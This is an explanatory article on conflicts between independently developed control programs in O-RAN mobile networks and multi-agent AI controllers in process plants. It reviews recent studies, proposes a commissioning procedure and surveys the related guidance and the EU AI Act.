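A mobile network's radio access network consists of its base stations and the equipment that controls them. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes specifications that let operators combine parts of this network from different suppliers. Its architecture has two platforms for control programs. The faster one runs xApps, which act at intervals between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and the slower one runs rApps, which act at intervals above 1 second. The base stations also have their own controllers, which can act within 10 milliseconds.

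The plant here is the radio network. Its controlled variables include download speeds, dropped calls and energy use. Its actuators are settings such as transmit power, antenna tilt and each user group's share of the radio capacity. Some of the control programs follow a formula, and others run trained policies.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) estimates that one cell has more than 2,000 adjustable settings. If 20 xApps share only five of them, an operator has about 10,000 possible clashes to check. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, traces the problem back to 4G, when networks first received self-adjusting functions. It also cites industry analysts who count more than 50 vendors building xApps and rApps for sale.

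### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict between xApps. The examples below come from Wadud and colleagues.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs set the same parameter | A program that prevents dropped calls and one that improves coverage both set the transmit power |
| Indirect | One program's setting affects a quantity that another program looks after | The coverage program tilts the antenna, and more calls drop |
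| Implicit | Two programs interfere through a dependency that nobody had listed | One program moves users to neighbouring cells to spread the load, while an energy saver lowers the power of those cells |

The official definitions of conflict have been criticized as unclear, especially on the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives sharper ones. Every program comes with a list of the settings it changes and a list of the quantities it affects. Two programs that share a setting are in direct conflict if their commands spoil a result. If they share only a quantity, or a known physical link connects their quantities, the conflict is indirect. If neither list overlaps and the programs still spoil each other's results, the conflict is implicit. An implicit conflict therefore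 means that a list is missing an effect, and the conflict becomes indirect once an engineer has measured that effect.

In process control, indirect and implicit conflicts correspond to the cross gains g₁₂ and g₂₁. The three classes show that such a gain exists, but not its size or sign. Pairs of programs with relative gains of 0.9 and −1 would both count as indirect conflicts, although the first pair interferes little and the second can become unstable.

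Li and colleagues add a class of conflict in which the objectives cannot be met together. In their trial on a real radio cell, one request was to limit a phone's download speed to 2 Mbit/s, and another was to guarantee the same phone at least 3 Mbit/s. The network could meet either request alone. Testing or retuning cannot resolve such a conflict, so someone has to decide which request to accept. The researchers' system accepted the limit and rejected the guarantee.

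### Screening programs before they run

Testing every pair of programs at every combination of speeds takes too long, so *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict the joint result from tests of each program alone. The method applies when two programs write to the same setting and each command replaces the previous one. The network then spends time under each program's choices in proportion to how often that program writes, so the prediction is an average of the two programs' separate results, weighted by those proportions. If one program writes every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

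The experiment used hardware that emulates radio conditions in the centre of Rome, with one base station and three users. An energy-saving program reduced the capacity given to each user group, and another program increased it to raise download speeds. The researchers scored each prediction by the largest vertical gap between the predicted and measured cumulative distributions of each quantity. The score is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

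| Gap for | Between the two programs run alone | Between prediction and joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Radio capacity allocated | 0.99 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Download speed | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

The prediction was worst when the energy saver acted every 2 seconds and its rival every 10. Brach del Prever and colleagues explain that the energy saver guarantees users enough capacity, so it responded to the state of the network and stopped cutting before it reached the low values where it was predicted to spend much of its time. They expect accuracy to fall when the programs strongly influence each other's decisions. Such influence is the hidden loop, so this kind of screening works least well where interaction is most dangerous.

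Li and colleagues tested a larger collection. They built 17 xApps, most of them with machine learning, and confirmed in a simulator that each improved its own target when it ran alone. They then posed ten problems in which the network already served some requests and an operator submitted new ones. A screening rule based on separate profiles admitted none of the new requests when its tolerance was strict. With a looser tolerance it admitted one, and the network met all its targets in only one of the ten problems. (With the strict tolerance it met them in six. This is odd, because a network that admits nothing new should keep working as before.)

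Their own system uses a language model to choose a combination, watches the result for two minutes, and has the model diagnose any failure before it tries again. On average it met all targets in 9 of the 10 problems and admitted 15.4 new requests. The comparison favours their system, because it had up to ten attempts and the screening rule had one. The system also learned from failures on the running network. An operator might accept two minutes of poor download speeds, but searching for a safe combination this way would be unacceptable in a gas plant.

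### Intercepting commands

Another remedy is to check commands on their way to the base station. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this over the air in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, using one base station and three Samsung phones. Every 10 seconds, two xApps following simple formulas divided the capacity between a priority group and an ordinary group of phones. One always split it evenly, while the other gave the priority group more as its share of the phones grew.

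With one phone in each group, the two formulas agree. When a third phone joined the priority group, one program requested 58% of the capacity for that group and the other requested 50%, and the network then switched back and forth between the two settings. The standard deviation of download speed averaged 2.96 Mbit/s in ten runs without a remedy and 0.65 Mbit/s, or 78% lower, in ten runs with an interceptor that always rejected the equal-split program's command. Average speed also rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s, but individual runs in both sets varied by much more than this.

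The test shows that interception works on real radio equipment. But the priority rule in effect switches one program off whenever the two disagree, and the operator could have had the same stability by never installing that program.

The O-RAN Software Community, which writes open-source software for these platforms, designed a gentler version. In O-RAN SC's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), a conflict manager keeps a record of recent commands, and an xApp can ask it whether a planned command would clash. Asking is optional, and the manager handles only direct conflicts. It gives the example of a user whom two programs keep sending back and forth between cells. (The reply contains a field named "isRequestConflicting", which is true when there is no conflict. A developer who trusted the name would send exactly the commands that clash.)

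### Bargaining over a shared setting

The platform can calculate a compromise between the programs instead of choosing a winner. One approach uses the Nash bargaining solution, which here maximises the product of the programs' benefits.

In a constructed example, an energy saver requests a transmit power of 20 W and a coverage program requests 40 W. Let x be the position between the two, from 0 at 20 W to 1 at 40 W. The energy saver's benefit is 1 − x, and the coverage program's is √x because the first extra watts help most. The product of the two benefits is largest at x = 1/3, or about 26.7 W. If the coverage program's vendor had declared a benefit of x instead, the answer would be 30 W, so a vendor can gain by misstating its benefit.

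*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the network, to predict which blend of two power requests would work best. The twin can drift away from the real network, so the method keeps comparing its predictions with measured results. When the error gets too large, it returns to the setting that has worked best so far. In simulations with a twin that was wrong by 10 decibels, this reduced the average shortfall against the ideal result from 11.19 to 0.55. The fallback needs a warm-up period and assumes that the best setting stays roughly the same.

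*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) also reports a large benefit in a simulation where the programs' commands changed the network as it ran. Its method raised data throughput by 11.75 Mbit/s, to 80.15 Mbit/s, and reduced violations by 34.6 percentage points compared with letting every command through.

Most of this evidence concerns direct conflicts between two programs. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) notes that in the closest earlier hardware tests, both programs acted on the same target. It extends the experiments to a program that divides capacity between groups and one that schedules individual users. The survey by Wadud and colleagues found few end-to-end evaluations of implicit conflicts and few checks on whether a remedy had worked.

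### What the O-RAN documents require

ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the European publication of the Alliance's architecture, contains two rules familiar to process engineers. If the platform for xApps fails, the base stations have to keep providing service, although they may lose some optimisation. For any given task, the slow control loop must also take "significantly longer" than the fast one for the solution to be stable. Process plants separate loop speeds in the same way, usually by a factor of five, but the O-RAN document gives no figure.

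The Alliance's specification also gives the xApp platform a conflict mitigation function, which Sultana and colleagues say must detect and resolve all three kinds of conflict. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) note in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* that the specifications require developers to train and validate each model offline before deployment, but that conflicts can still arise in operation.

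Guidance on handling those conflicts is at an earlier stage. The O-RAN Alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) announced a first technical report on conflicts between xApps, which recommended further work towards binding rules. The Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) added a first report on conflicts in the services that rApps use and a second version of a study on conflicting policies sent from the slower platform to the faster one, both of which offer recommendations. Neither announcement mentions a test that two programs must pass before an operator runs them together.

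### Several agents in one gas plant

In 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that it had commissioned several AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents control the removal of hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. A circulating solution of chemicals called amines absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. The agents use a reinforcement learning method that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

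Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, starting with a simulator, and kept the plant's existing safety functions. It reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, ran more steadily, and needed less manual intervention.

These figures describe the plant with its agents working. Yokogawa does not seem to have published how it divided the actuators among them, whether they exchange information, or how the plant behaves when one stops. These details probably matter because the amine flow and the steam supply affect each other. A larger flow of amine needs more steam to clean it, and badly cleaned amine absorbs less gas, so the plant needs a larger flow. If one agent set the flow and another the steam, each would change the process that the other controls. Yokogawa supplied all the agents and could train them together, so the project is weak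 evidence about agents from separate developers.

### A procedure for connecting a new controller

No published standard seems to fully cover separately trained agents on one process plant. The following procedure combines process-control tools with the O-RAN practices. The plant's operator should lead it, because the owner of a single agent usually cannot carry out steps 2, 5 and 6.

1. List who moves what. For each controller, record its actuators, readings, targets and speed, and how its owner may change it. Include protection relays and human operators, since both affected the voltage before the Iberian blackout. The list reveals direct conflicts and incompatible targets before anyone touches the plant.
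2. Measure the gains with the other controllers off, then with them on. The first set gives the gain matrix and the relative gains. The second shows what the new agent will actually face. If it differs from what the relative gains predict, either the matrix is wrong or a neighbour is not holding its target.
3. Check the pairing. A negative relative gain means that an agent may learn the wrong sign or that the plant may fail when a loop drops out. Swapping actuators at this stage costs little, whereas later it means retraining.
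4. Define a fallback for every controller. Its actuator could hold its last position, move to a safe one, or go back to a conventional controller. Engineers need this before the next step, because "out of service" means that the fallback is running.
5. Test every combination of controllers in and out of service, first in a simulator that contains the real policies. This catches plants that are stable only while a particular controller is running.
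6. Connect one controller at a time, with limited authority. If something goes wrong, the latest change is the likely cause, and the limits contain the damage.
7. Name an owner for the joint behaviour. This person or company receives all the logs, can refuse an update and decides when to repeat the tests. Otherwise, every owner can show that its own controller passed.

### Why every combination matters

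A constructed plant with three agents shows why step 6 cannot replace step 5:

y₁ = u₁ + 2·u₂

y₂ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

y₃ = u₁ + u₃

Agent 1 controls y₁ with u₁, and likewise for the others. All three have integral action and run at the same speed, and the plant settles instantly.

| Agents in service | Result |
|---|---|
| Any one alone | errors die out |
| 1 and 3 | errors die out |
| 2 and 3 | errors die out |
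| 1, 2 and 3 | errors die out |
| 1 and 2 | errors grow |

Suppose the operator connects agent 1, then agent 3, then agent 2. The plant is stable at every stage, however gradually the operator increases each new agent's speed. Months later, the owner of agent 3 disconnects it for maintenance, and the errors in the other two loops begin to double about every 1.7 units of time. The errors also grow, but more slowly, if the owner instead makes agent 3 more cautious by slowing it to less than about 62% of the others' speed.

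If the operator had connected agents 1 and 2 first, the problem would have appeared immediately. Step 3 would also have revealed it, because agent 3's loop has a relative gain of −1. Testing the combinations is still worthwhile, because the gain matrix may be wrong and a trained policy may not behave like an integral controller.

Each added controller doubles the number of possible combinations of running controllers, so when a tenth joins nine others, 512 combinations include it. Testing them all is feasible in a simulator but not on a real plant. There, the operator can switch off each controller in turn, and then each group that is likely to fail together because its members share a power supply, a network connection or a vendor's update. The data centres that left the Virginia grid at the same moment were such a group.

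### What to watch during connection

Before step 6, the new agent can run for a while with its output disconnected, so that engineers can compare its decisions with the existing controller's. This reveals faults such as a wrong unit or a frozen sensor, but not interaction between the controllers, because the plant never responds to the new agent's decisions.

Limited authority could mean letting the agent move its valve only 5% either side of the position the old controller would choose. If the agent keeps jumping between its limits, as the reactor feed did in Venkat's simulation, it is probably working against a neighbouring controller. Engineers should record the actuators as well as the controlled variables, because the controlled variables can stay on target during a clash, as both temperatures did in the two offices where a heater worked against a cooler.

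A tight limit can also cause the kind of dropout that step 5 is meant to cover, because an agent stuck at its limit is in effect out of service. In the three-agent plant above, a tight limit on agent 3 could let the other two become unstable. The operator should widen the limits only after the plant has gone through a change of target and a real disturbance in each loop, and has then settled for several times its slowest response time. If an agent keeps learning, its owner also has to agree on how and when to install updates.

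### What authorities ask for

Grid connection studies come closest to this procedure. Before a new power plant connects, the grid operator simulates it together with the existing network, using a model that the plant's owner must supply. In the United States, the energy regulator's Order No. 2023 made operators study proposed plants in groups instead of one at a time. These studies cover joint behaviour, but they go out of date when an owner changes the control software without telling the grid operator.

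In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance's four principles for operators are to understand the risks of AI, check that a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes. The last two overlap with steps 4 and 7. None of the principles is about interaction between several AI controllers.

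Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act originally required developers of these systems to meet rules on risk management, documentation, robustness and human oversight from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the national governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date.

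The Act partly covers joint behaviour. Each developer must document how its system interacts with other AI systems, and the system should withstand faults that arise from this interaction. After a sale, the developer's monitoring must include an analysis of the interaction where relevant. But these duties fall on each developer separately, and the Act does not name anyone to test the combination. A developer who cannot see a competitor's controller can describe the interaction only from its own side. Many agents may also fall outside this category. An agent that saves steam, for example, may not count as a safety component, even if its loop can destabilise one.
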